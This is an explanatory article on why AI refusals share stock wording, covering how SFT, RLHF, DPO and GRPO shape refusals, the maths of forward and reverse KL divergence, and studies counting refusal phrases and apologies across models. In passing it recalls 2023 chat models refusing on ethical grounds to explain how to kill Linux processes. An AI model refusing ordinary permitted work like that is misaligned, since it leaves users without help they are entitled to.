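# Reverse KL, preference training and the uniform wording of AI refusals

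## How refusals are trained, and what the two KL divergences measure

A refusal is a reply in which a language model declines to do what the user asked. Developers of chatbots train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud, abuse and similar harms, and many of the resulting replies sound like "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts from 14 categories to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model produced 144 refusals that gave no reason, and 72% of those, about a hundred, were identical. A stock refusal is a fixed or nearly fixed phrase like this that recurs across many different requests. Models learn from a large part of the web, which contains most of the ways to say no in English, so why does training leave so few in use?

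The uniform wording of AI refusals has three candidate explanations. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model, may narrow the wording by itself. The reward that guides the optimiser may favour one wording over others. The example replies that the model learns to imitate may already contain the stock phrase. The argument that the optimiser is responsible usually relies on a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and judging that argument requires some knowledge of the stages of training and of what the quantity measures.

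### Where refusals enter training

Developers begin with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and does not reliably refuse requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first stage that teaches it to refuse. Developers gather prompts with example replies and adjust the model to make those replies likely. For a harmful prompt, the example reply is a refusal. In the training data behind *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), each refusal consists of a boilerplate statement and a rationale. A model can write the example replies. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI gives a reasoning model the prompt and the written safety policy for that kind of request. A second model removes unsafe answers, and the model being trained then learns to produce the remaining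 answers from the prompt alone.

The next stage, preference training, uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two replies, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a network that scores a reply to a given prompt. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. A refusal may be the preferred reply to a request for malware, or the rejected reply to a user who asks how to kill a Linux process.

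Many training recipes add another round of reinforcement learning, in which a program (for example, one that checks mathematical answers) or another model scores the responses. Developers differ in whether they train refusals in this round. OpenAI rewarded its earlier reasoning models, such as o3, for refusing when they should. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues multiply a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, so a curt refusal counts as safe but receives little reward.

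*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives prompt counts for each stage of post-training. The safety category makes up 110,295 of the 2,152,112 prompts (about 5%) in the Instruct model's SFT mix and 26,671 of the 259,922 prompts (about 10%) in its DPO mix. Not every safety prompt calls for a refusal, since such datasets also include harmless requests that look dangerous. In many of the DPO pairs, the preferred reply comes from a large Qwen model and the rejected reply from a much smaller one, so no person chose between them. The reinforcement-learning mix has no safety category; its prompts cover instruction following, mathematics, coding and general chat.

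Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models gave unsafe answers at successive stages of training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful prompts, the rate was 39.0% for the base model and 3.0% for the Instruct model after SFT. DPO then raised the rate, and it was 3.9% for the final model, after reinforcement learning. On another set, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% for the base model to 4.8% after SFT, and was 9.8% for the final model. These figures measure harmful help, not refusals or their wording, and rest on one sampled answer per prompt. Still, the drop at SFT was large enough to leave later stages little room to lower the rate further.

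Later stages can still shift a model's safety behaviour without any safety prompts. When the Olmo team prolonged reinforcement learning for its 32-billion-parameter Think model, on a mix that again had no safety category, the model's score on the team's safety benchmarks rose from 68.8 to 83.6. So it is risky to credit a habit of refusal to one stage just because that stage contains the refusals. Lambert makes a related point in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, about the chat models of 2023, one of which declined on ethical grounds to explain how to "harm" Linux processes. He considers it inaccurate to blame the training method for such failures, because it worked together with developers' guidelines for curating data. He is discussing when models refuse, but the same caution seems sensible for how they word their refusals.

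### KL divergence in two directions

A KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. Here the outcomes are replies to a prompt. A language model in training, which the literature calls the policy, gives every possible reply some probability. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of reply y, and T(y) for the probability of the same reply under a target distribution, the one that training would reach if it succeeded perfectly. Then:

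Reverse KL: KL(π || T) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / T(y)]

Forward KL: KL(T || π) = Σ T(y) · log[T(y) / π(y)]

Σ denotes a sum over all replies, and log is the natural logarithm. Both divergences are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Reverse KL measures how much more likely replies are under the policy than under the target, averaged over the policy's replies. Forward KL measures how much more likely replies are under the target than under the policy, averaged over the target's replies, so a reply that the target gives often and the policy almost never gives adds a lot to it.

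Suppose a harmful prompt has only three possible replies: refusal A ("I can't help with that"), refusal B (the same message in other words), and an answer that complies. The target splits its probability almost evenly between the refusals. A narrow policy nearly always gives refusal A, while an even policy gives each reply a third of the time.

| | Refusal A | Refusal B | Compliance | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
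|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow policy | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.633 | 1.581 |
| Even policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.681 | 0.321 |

For the narrow policy the sums run as follows, with one term for each reply in the order of the table:

Reverse: 0.98 · log(0.98/0.49) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.49) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.02) = 0.679 − 0.039 − 0.007 = 0.633

Forward: 0.49 · log(0.49/0.98) + 0.49 · log(0.49/0.01) + 0.02 · log(0.02/0.01) = −0.340 + 1.907 + 0.014 = 1.581

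Nearly all of the forward KL comes from refusal B, which the target gives half the time and the narrow policy almost never gives. This difference adds little to the reverse KL, which weights each response by the policy's own probability, here 0.01. If the policy never gave refusal B or complied, the forward KL would be infinite, but the reverse KL would be only 0.713.

The narrow policy therefore scores slightly better on reverse KL, while the even policy scores much better on forward KL. In this example, the even policy has the more varied refusals, but it is also the unsafe one, since it complies with the harmful request one time in three. Forward KL penalizes this only slightly, because it averages over the target's replies and the target seldom complies.

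Textbooks usually illustrate the difference by fitting one bell curve to a target with two equal peaks. Suppose each peak is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at −3 and +3. Under reverse KL, the best fit settles on one peak and ignores the other, because reverse KL heavily penalises probability placed in the gap between them. Under forward KL, the best fit has the mean and variance of the whole target, which gives a broad curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of about 3.2. This curve covers both peaks but is highest at 0, where the target is almost empty and the curve's density is about 28 times the target's. This is why reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" (a mode is a peak) and forward KL is called "mass-covering".

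The picture depends on the fitted family being too simple. One bell curve can't match a target with two peaks, and the direction of the KL determines how it misses. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) repeats the exercise with a flexible family that can give each outcome its own probability, and there fully minimising the KL in either direction recovers both peaks. Likewise, in the table above, a policy free to choose any three probabilities would copy the target and bring both divergences to zero. A language model is a very flexible family, but training never finds the exact minimum, and researchers disagree about whether mode-seeking explains the model's loss of variety.

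### The objective, its optimum and the DPO loss

Preference training with a reward model usually maximises this objective:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) || π₀(· | x))

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a reply that the policy π produces for it, and r(x, y) is the reward for that reply. E is the average over prompts and replies. The reference model π₀ is a frozen earlier model, normally the one SFT produced. The notation π(· | x) means the policy's whole distribution over replies to x. The KL penalty is also averaged over prompts, and the positive number β sets its weight.

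*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) lists three problems that the KL penalty should limit: drift away from normal language, over-optimisation of an imperfect reward, and forgetting of earlier skills. Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty is also meant to keep the model's output diverse and stop it collapsing onto single high-reward answers. Developers therefore adopted the reverse KL term partly to preserve variety, although the mode-seeking account connects that term with the loss of variety.

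For a given prompt, one distribution maximises the objective exactly:

T(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The target distribution of KL-penalised training weights each reply by the product of its probability under the reference model and exp(reward/β). Dividing each product by Z(x), the sum of these products over all replies, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Reducing β gives differences in reward more influence and moves the target further from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives refusal A with probability 0.3, refusal B with 0.1 and compliance with 0.6, and the reward is 1 for either refusal and 0 for compliance. With β = 1, the formula multiplies each refusal's probability by about 2.7, and after division by Z(x) the probability of compliance is still 36%. With β = 0.25, the multiplier is about 55 and the probability of compliance falls to 2.7%.

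DPO replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a loss on pairs:

L(π) = −E[ log σ( β · log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β · log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ) ]

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply, y⁻ is the rejected reply, and E is the average over the pairs in the dataset. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

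DPO aims at the same optimum because it uses the formula for T, solved for the reward: r(x, y) = β · log[T(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x). In the usual model of preferences, a labeller prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), so the unknown Z(x) cancels. However, training on a finite set of pairs may not lead a model to that optimum. Rafailov and colleagues also assume that both replies in a pair come from the reference model, whereas the Olmo team took many of its pairs from Qwen models.

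### Penalty and distance

KL appears in this theory in two roles, which are easy to confuse. As a penalty, KL(π || π₀) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. As a distance to the target, KL(π || T) measures how far the policy still is from the optimum. The link between them takes one line of algebra. The formula for T implies that r(x, y) equals β · log T(y | x) + β · log Z(x) − β · log π₀(y | x), and with this in place of the reward, the objective for a single prompt becomes:

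J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π || T)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so maximising reward minus the penalty is the same as minimising the reverse KL to the target, T. The penalty alone pulls the policy towards the reference model, which may well produce many different refusals, whereas the reverse KL to T pulls it towards a distribution that may be much narrower, depending on the rewards, the reference model and β.

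The distinction matters most when someone proposes to swap reverse KL for forward KL. Reversing the penalty to KL(π₀ || π) does not turn training into a forward-KL fit to the target T. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum then belongs to a different family of distributions, β · π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant larger than the highest reward. They also prove that the gradient of this objective, the direction in which it pushes the model, is in general not that of a forward KL to any fixed target. Minimising the forward KL to T would mean imitating replies drawn from T, and no practical method draws them exactly. SFT does imitate examples, though, so an ordinary recipe already uses forward KL in its first stage, with the distribution of example replies as the target.

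Training in practice departs from these formulas, which matters for any argument about reverse KL. Summing over all possible replies is infeasible, so training software samples replies from the policy and estimates the penalty from the log ratio of their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. Shah and colleagues find that if the software subtracts the plain log ratio from the reward, the updates follow the gradient of the true reverse KL on average, provided that the samples come from the current policy. They also find that the updates do not follow this gradient in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm that puts a different estimate directly into the loss. Some developers omit the penalty altogether. *Olmo 3* describes this as common practice, and its reinforcement-learning stage has no KL term in either direction, so nothing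 in that stage's objective ties the policy to a reference model.

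## How uniform refusals are, and how their wording has changed

GPT-4o's hundred or so identical refusals show uniformity across prompts, since the same phrase answers many different requests. A model can also be uniform across repeated samples of one prompt, giving nearly the same reply each time. Neither kind of uniformity implies the other. A model that picks at random among ten stock phrases, whatever the request, varies its replies to any one prompt but uses only ten phrases in all. A model with one fixed reply tailored to each request has no stock phrase, but it repeats itself whenever it gets the same request again.

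The formulas for KL-penalised training describe the distribution of replies to a single prompt. Showing that the optimiser narrows that distribution therefore requires several replies to the same prompt, but most counts of refusals take one reply to each of many prompts.

Refusals can also make the same moves in different words. A move is something the reply does, such as apologising, giving a moral reason or offering an alternative. One reply might be "I can't explain how to open that lock, because it could let someone into a stranger's home. I can help you choose a safer one", and another "Stalking does real damage, so I won't write this message. Would a letter you never send be useful?" They have almost no phrases in common, but both decline, give a moral reason and offer an alternative.

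### Measures of uniformity

Researchers measure uniformity in several ways, which can give different results for the same refusals. For example, set A might contain "I can't help with that" three times and "Sorry, that would be illegal" once, while set B contains "I can't help with that", "I can't assist with that", "I can't comply with that" and "I can't engage with that".

| Measure | Set A | Set B |
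|---|---|---|
| Share of the commonest reply | 75% | 25% |
| Share of the commonest first word | 75% | 100% |
| Distinct two-word sequences | 8 of 16 (0.50) | 10 of 16 (0.63) |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.10 | 0 |

The four refusals in set B all differ as whole replies, but they all begin with the same word. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, uses a quantity that equals 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common first token. It is 1 for set B and 1.33 for set A, and would be 4 if all four refusals began differently.

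The third row is an example of distinct n-grams, a measure that divides the number of different n-word sequences by the total number of such sequences. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) averages it over sequences of one to five words. The ratio falls as a sample grows, because common words recur, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal length. *RLCD* (2023), a paper on a training method, uses 10,000 words from each model and cuts every reply off at 20 words. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored lower on prompts that test harmlessness because the model's refusals, though often correct, were repetitive. A low score on a general diversity test may therefore partly reflect how often a model refuses.

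A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a sentence, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two embeddings is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. In the table, every "I can't" sentence has the invented embedding (1, 0) and the sentence about illegality has (0.8, 0.6), so the distance between them is 0.2. Three of the six pairs in set A have this distance and the other three have a distance of 0, so the mean is 0.1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) averages the cosine distance over all pairs among 16 replies to the same prompt. Embeddings reflect meaning more than wording, so this measure can miss a change of phrase. Across different prompts, it also picks up differences in the topics of the requests.

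### Sixteen models and 200 harmful prompts

Li and colleagues made the broadest count of refusals, coding both the reasons models give and the moves they make. They took 132 of their 200 prompts from SORRY-Bench and 68 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They collected 3,200 replies from 16 models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Qwen. Four of the 16 are reasoning modes of models that were also tested without reasoning, so the study covers 12 different models.

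The coding has three layers. The first records whether the reply complies with the request fully, in part or not at all. Coders judge this by what the reply delivers, even if it announces something else. The second applies only to replies that do not comply, and records the reason given: none (a "bare" refusal), a lack of ability, the developer's policy, or ethics, which includes harm and illegality. The phrase "As an AI" does not count as a reason. The third records the form: whether the reply declines explicitly or leaves the user to infer the refusal, and which of 11 further features it contains, such as an apology, a hedge or an offer of other help.

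Two of the researchers first coded 100 replies independently. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 1 for the first two layers and averaged 0.953 for the third. GPT-5.5 then coded the full set. Its kappa against the final human labels was 0.857 for compliance, 0.860 for reasons and 0.925 for apologies, but only 0.585 for "normative suggestions", in which the reply presents another course as morally better. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed perfectly with GPT-5.5 on apologies, but their kappa on normative suggestions was only 0.408. The figures for apologies are therefore much more reliable than those for normative suggestions.

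The models complied with 21% of the requests, fully or in part. Safety filters blocked another 2% before the model's reply reached the user, and the models replied to the other 77% without complying. Of these 2,461 refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% were bare, 6% cited policy and 1% cited a lack of ability. GPT-4o and the two Llama 3.1 models produced 390 of the 567 bare refusals. Among the other 13 models, only 9% of refusals were bare.

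The table gives the share of each model's refusals that show a feature, leaving out the reasoning modes.

| Model | No reason | Apology | Calls request wrong | Offers other help | Gives other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 94% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 40% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 4% | 61% | 85% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 40% | 88% | 76% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 0% | 78% | 56% | 35% |
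| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 1% | 82% | 71% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 4% | 91% | 13% | 67% |
| Grok 4.20 | 10% | 25% | 78% | 56% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 0% | 11% | 33% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 0% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 14% | 84% | 57% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 61% | 72% | 52% | 45% |

Across all 16 models, 90% of refusals were explicit, and only 3% opened with an explanation. GPT-5.5, the judge, labelled none as hedges ("I don't think I can do this"). The human coders found no hedges in the 100 replies they coded either, so the validation set could not show whether GPT-5.5 would label one correctly.

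Li and colleagues give the share of identical replies only for GPT-4o, where it works out to about two thirds of all refusals, bare or not. For the Llama models they list the usual sentences, "I can't fulfill that request" for the smaller and "I can't assist with that request" for the larger, without saying how often each occurs. Their count of bare refusals for the larger Llama is 105 in the main results but 154, the number of all its refusals, in the appendix on templates. They describe newer models' refusals as more varied in meaning but do not count phrases for those models. The description is plausible, since a refusal that gives a reason specific to the request uses words that refusals of other requests would not.

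The moves in a refusal vary somewhat with the topic. Refusals about suicide and self-harm contain the most empathy and apology, yet about 40% of them call the request wrong. The mix of topics also complicates comparisons between models, because each model's percentages cover only the prompts it refused (110 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 183 for Llama 3.1 8B). Model size and reasoning mode had no consistent effect. The two Llama models differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per feature and the two Qwen models by 8.7, while switching reasoning on changed each feature by an average of 2.0 points.

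Li and colleagues later tested whether their results depended on the sample by sending 262 prompts, 138 of them from the original set, to the 13 models still available. The rates of the various features had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the original rates and differed from them by 3.4 points on average. On the shared prompts alone, the correlation was 0.975 and the average difference was 3.0 points. A model's feature rates are therefore stable from one collection to the next. But these rates are averages, so they don't show how similar two replies to the same prompt are.

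*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found similar differences between developers using a simpler coding scheme. The study used GPT-4o to sort the replies of nine models into five strategies, from flat refusal to full compliance. OpenAI's GPT-4 models used flat refusal most, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to decline and point to something related. The models seldom gave general information without openly refusing, although users in the study liked this way of withholding an answer best.

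### How refusals open

Refusals are often most uniform in their first words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) gives "I cannot", "I apologize" and "I am unable" as typical openings. In *From Threat to Tool* (2025), Chae, Jin and Kim tallied the first five words of the safe replies that three small open models gave to 2,000 harmful prompts.

| Model | Commonest opening | Replies | Ten commonest openings together |
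|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | "I can't accommodate that request." | 249 | 1,119 |
| Mistral 7B | "It's important to note that" | 192 | 701 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | "I'm sorry, but I cannot" | 240 | 576 |

Ten openings cover at least 56% of Llama's safe replies, 35% of Mistral's and 29% of Qwen's. These shares are minimums because they are calculated from all 2,000 replies, some of which may have been unsafe. All ten of Llama's openings begin with "I can't", and the three most common differ only in the verb ("accommodate", "fulfill", "support"), much like set B above. Seven of Qwen's ten begin with "I'm sorry" or "I'm really sorry". Mistral's ten are the least alike, and some of the replies that use them may be cautious answers instead of refusals.

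Even the most common opening accounts for only about one in eight replies from Llama and Qwen and one in ten from Mistral. The replies reuse a frame with a few interchangeable parts, and that frame differs by developer. Any explanation of stock refusals has to account for this difference. If training simply pushed every model towards the most natural English refusal, the three lists of openings should look more alike.

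The first tokens of refusals are even more uniform. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) pooled ten replies per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B to questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. "I" opened the large majority of refusals and almost none of the other answers, which most often began with "The" or "To". For Qwen3-8B, the same was true of "I" and "As" (from "As a language model") combined. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) lists the words for "I" in German, Chinese and Russian among the typical first tokens of refusals, and the start of an apology in Japanese and Korean. But first tokens don't capture differences in the words that follow, so "I can't", "I won't" and "I'm sorry" all count as the same start.

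Labunets compared the refusals of a small OLMo 2 model with the example replies to the same prompts in WildJailbreak, a safety dataset. The model's refusals began in far fewer ways. The study's design explains part of this gap, because Labunets picked prompts so that the example replies would begin in up to 16 different ways.

### Repeated samples of one prompt

There is less evidence on repeated samples. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) sampled 1,000 replies to each of 100 harmful prompts at temperature 1, the setting that leaves a model's token probabilities unchanged. Qwen2.5-14B gave 99,699 different replies out of 100,000, and the most common one made up 0.03% of the total. Llama 3 8B gave 67,289 different replies, and the most common one made up 2.37%.

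Akhondzadeh and colleagues pooled the replies over all prompts, but their totals mean that Qwen gave at least 997 different replies per prompt on average, and Llama at least 672. Some of these replies were not refusals. Even so, neither model came close to repeating one fixed reply.

The same researchers also tested versions of both models that had been further trained on template refusals as a defence against attacks. The Qwen version gave 268 different replies, one of which made up 99.66% of the total. The Llama version gave 161, one of which made up 99.74%. Refusals can therefore collapse almost entirely into one reply, but this did not happen in the ordinary versions of the two models.

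Counting exact matches makes long replies look more varied than short ones. Suppose a model picks the most likely next word 97% of the time. It will produce its most likely six-word refusal in 83% of samples, but its most likely 100-word refusal in only 5%. So a model that starts explaining its refusals will repeat a refusal word for word far less often, even if each word is as predictable as before.

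Measures of shared passages would be more informative, but so far they come from other tasks. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that when models trained with RLHF continued the same short prompt many times, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of the continuations on average. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measures how diverse repeated replies are at successive stages of training, for tasks such as summarising and creative writing. On one set of news summaries, an adjusted count of distinct n-grams fell from 1.09 for the base model to 0.72 for the final Instruct model, but on a set of general instructions it rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Because results differ this much by task, a figure from summaries is a poor guide to refusals. None of these studies counts shared passages or shared moves among repeated refusals of one prompt, which would be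 the most useful measurement for assessing the argument about the optimiser.

### The decline of the apology

The clearest change is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have almost stopped apologising when they refuse. Li and colleagues found apologies in more than 90% of refusals by GPT-4o and Claude Opus 3, the two companies' models from early 2024. The rate was 40% for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and between 0% and 4% for the models of early 2026. The repeat collection could not confirm the whole series because GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were no longer available.

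Other developers' models do not follow this trend. The Llama 3.1 models, also from 2024, apologised in 0% of their refusals, while the later Qwen3-32B apologised in 61%. The smaller Qwen3-8B apologised in 14%, so the rate can differ widely even within one model family.

OpenAI's written guidance once said that a refusal should usually be one sentence, with a brief apology and a brief statement of inability, and should never preach. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, quotes this guidance. When asked for a message to deceive a named person, GPT-4.1 followed it and replied, "Sorry, I can't assist with that request". Claude 3.7 Sonnet apologised and then explained what was wrong with the request, while Gemini 2 called it "dangerous and unethical". GPT-5.3's refusals are more like Claude's and Gemini's than GPT-4.1's, but they rarely apologise.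 Li and colleagues leave open whether developers removed the apology on purpose or whether it disappeared as a side effect of other training.

Newer models probably vary their wording more than GPT-4o did, since they usually give a reason that depends on the request, but their refusals contain much the same elements. GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, which come from three companies, all decline explicitly in at least 94% of their refusals, call the request wrong in 61% to 82%, and offer other help in 56% to 85%. Li and colleagues do not report how often these elements occur together, but the separate rates imply that at least 46% of GPT-5.3's refusals and 53% of Claude Opus 4.6's contain both a moral judgement and an offer of other help.

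## The view that the optimiser narrows the wording

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own replies, so a refusal it gives often has more chances to be rewarded than one it gives rarely. According to the first explanation of stock refusals, this alone lets one phrase crowd out others that are just as good. Training would then narrow the wording even if all the phrases earned the same reward and the example replies were varied. DPO does not sample new replies during training, so the explanation needs a different mechanism there. Lowering the probability of a rejected reply can shift probability to the reply that was already most likely.

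### How one phrase gets ahead

Suppose a model answers a harmful prompt with refusal A, B or C, each with probability 0.2, and complies with probability 0.4. The reward is 1 for any refusal and 0 for compliance. GRPO samples a group of replies to the prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group of four contains A twice, B once and one compliant reply, the average reward is 0.75. Each refusal scores +0.58 and the compliant reply scores −1.73.

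A language model turns numbers called logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. For simplicity, this example treats each reply as one option with its own logit. The update adds up the scores for each option, so A's logit rises twice as much as B's, and C's does not change because C was not in the group. With a step size of 1 and the update averaged over the four replies, the probabilities become 28% for A, 24% for B, 21% for C and 27% for compliance.

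From this point A needs no more luck. It now appears in the average group more often than B or C, so its logit rises faster. Following the average update in small steps, with no KL penalty, gives these probabilities:

| Stage | Refusal A | Refusal B | Refusal C | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| After the first group | 28% | 24% | 21% | 27% |
| Later | 46% | 31% | 22% | 0.8% |
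| Much later | 65% | 22% | 13% | 0.03% |

If training continued for ever, A's share would approach 100%. But its growth slows as the model complies less often, because GRPO makes no update from a group whose replies all earn the same reward. When the model complies 0.8% of the time, about one in 16 groups of eight replies contains a compliant one. At 0.03%, about one in 500 does. A's final share therefore depends on how long training lasts and how often the model still complies.

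In the example, A led because of one lucky draw, not because the reward favoured it. In a real model the lead would more likely come from SFT, which largely determines which refusal is most common when reinforcement learning begins. The optimiser can explain why a lead grows, but not why the leading phrase is an apology in one developer's models and a bare "I can't" in another's.

A KL penalty works against the drift. In the target distribution T, replies with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model, here 1:1:1, so the penalty pushes the probabilities of B and C back up. The self-reinforcing process is therefore strongest when developers use a very small penalty or none, so blaming reverse KL seems odd at first.

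Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, argue that reverse KL is present even without a penalty. Maximising the reward plus α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, is the same as minimising the reverse KL to a target proportional to exp(reward/α). Plain GRPO has no entropy bonus, which corresponds to letting α shrink to zero, so the target contains only the reply with the highest reward. This reasoning suits tasks with a single best answer. When three refusals tie for the highest reward, the target gives each of them a third of the probability, so the preference for A comes from the path of training.

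### Experiments on optimisation problems, mathematics and SQL

The experiments used to argue that reverse KL causes narrowing involve mathematics and code, not refusals. Li, Li and colleagues compared GRPO with their own method, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), which adds a term to GRPO's loss. For each group of eight replies, this term is the average squared difference between the share each reply would have in proportion to exp(reward/α) and the share the policy gives it after a correction for length. The term is meant to approximate forward KL.

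The main test used ten kinds of combinatorial problem, such as finding a short route through a set of cities or colouring a graph with few colours. These problems have many valid solutions of differing quality, so a model that settles on the first kind of valid solution it finds should score well on validity but poorly on quality. The quality ratio compares each solution with a standard solver's and counts an invalid solution as 0. All the models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

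| Measure | GRPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Problems shown as images: valid solutions | 55.7% | 61.9% |
| Problems shown as images: quality ratio | 38.4% | 43.1% |
| Problems given as text: quality ratio | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| Six mathematics benchmarks: average score | 42.5% | 44.5% |

Li, Li and colleagues also gave each model up to 16 attempts at the image problems. With all 16, the model trained with GRPO found a valid solution 96.0% of the time, but its quality ratio levelled off at 51.9%. The model trained with DMPO found a valid solution 97.9% of the time and reached a quality ratio of 58.3%. They infer that the DMPO model could still produce several kinds of good solution, while the GRPO model repeatedly produced a few mediocre ones.

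These results are better evidence for DMPO than for the diagnosis. The KL penalty had zero weight in every run, so the experiment does not compare a reverse KL penalty with a forward one. When the researchers replaced the squared difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric divergence based on KL, the quality ratio on the image problems was 38.6%, barely above GRPO's. GRPO's answers also shrank during training from about 600 tokens to fewer than 200, while DMPO's stayed at around 400, so part of the gain may come from longer reasoning. DMPO had lower entropy than GRPO, although it is meant to spread probability over more solutions. Li, Li and colleagues call this "structured diversity", but do not count the different solutions each model gives.

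Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, counted the solution styles a model used before and after reinforcement learning. They built the model to answer database questions in SQL, a query language, using five styles that can be told apart by how the answer opens, and sampled 32 answers to each question. The original model used all five styles. After GRPO with a reverse KL penalty, most answers were in one style, while the model trained with a forward KL term still used several.

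This experiment is the closest match to stock refusals. The reward depends on the result of the query, so the five styles are equals, as refusals A, B and C are. The researchers identified the styles by their openings, which is also where refusals are most uniform. However, the comparison has no run without a penalty, so it cannot show whether reverse KL caused the collapse or merely failed to stop it.

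Their larger experiments suggest that reverse KL did not stop the narrowing. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on BIRD, a set of SQL questions, and tested it on BIRD and on Spider, which covers other databases. The table gives the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts.

| Training | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO, no KL term | 67.7% | 80.6% |
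| DAPO (a variant of GRPO), no KL term | 69.0% | 76.7% |
| Reverse KL | 71.8% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL | 71.6% | 85.7% |

All four kinds of training raised accuracy on a single attempt at BIRD, from 42.4% to around 60%, but lowered the share of problems solved within 16 attempts. That share fell most without a KL term, and forward and reverse KL did about equally well. Reverse KL did worse than forward KL on mathematics benchmarks, which the SQL training did not cover. The model's average there over many attempts was 60.4% before training, 61.0% after forward KL, 52.4% after GRPO without a KL term and 48.5% after reverse KL.

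The forward KL runs also handled the data differently. Li, Zhou and colleagues set aside the 2,248 training questions, out of 8,958, that the original model got right in at least six of eight attempts, and trained the model to reproduce its own correct answers to them. They applied no penalty to the other questions. In the reverse KL run, every question went through reinforcement learning with a penalty. Rehearsing correct answers may explain some of the difference in results, regardless of which divergence was used.

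Reinforcement learning also doesn't always narrow what a model can do. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, trained two Qwen mathematics models with GRPO on 3,000 problems and gave them 128 attempts at each problem from five competitions. The average share solved at least once fell from 40.0% to 36.7% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but rose from 34.7% to 48.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model. They suggest that the smaller model's distribution was more concentrated before GRPO, which sharpened it further.

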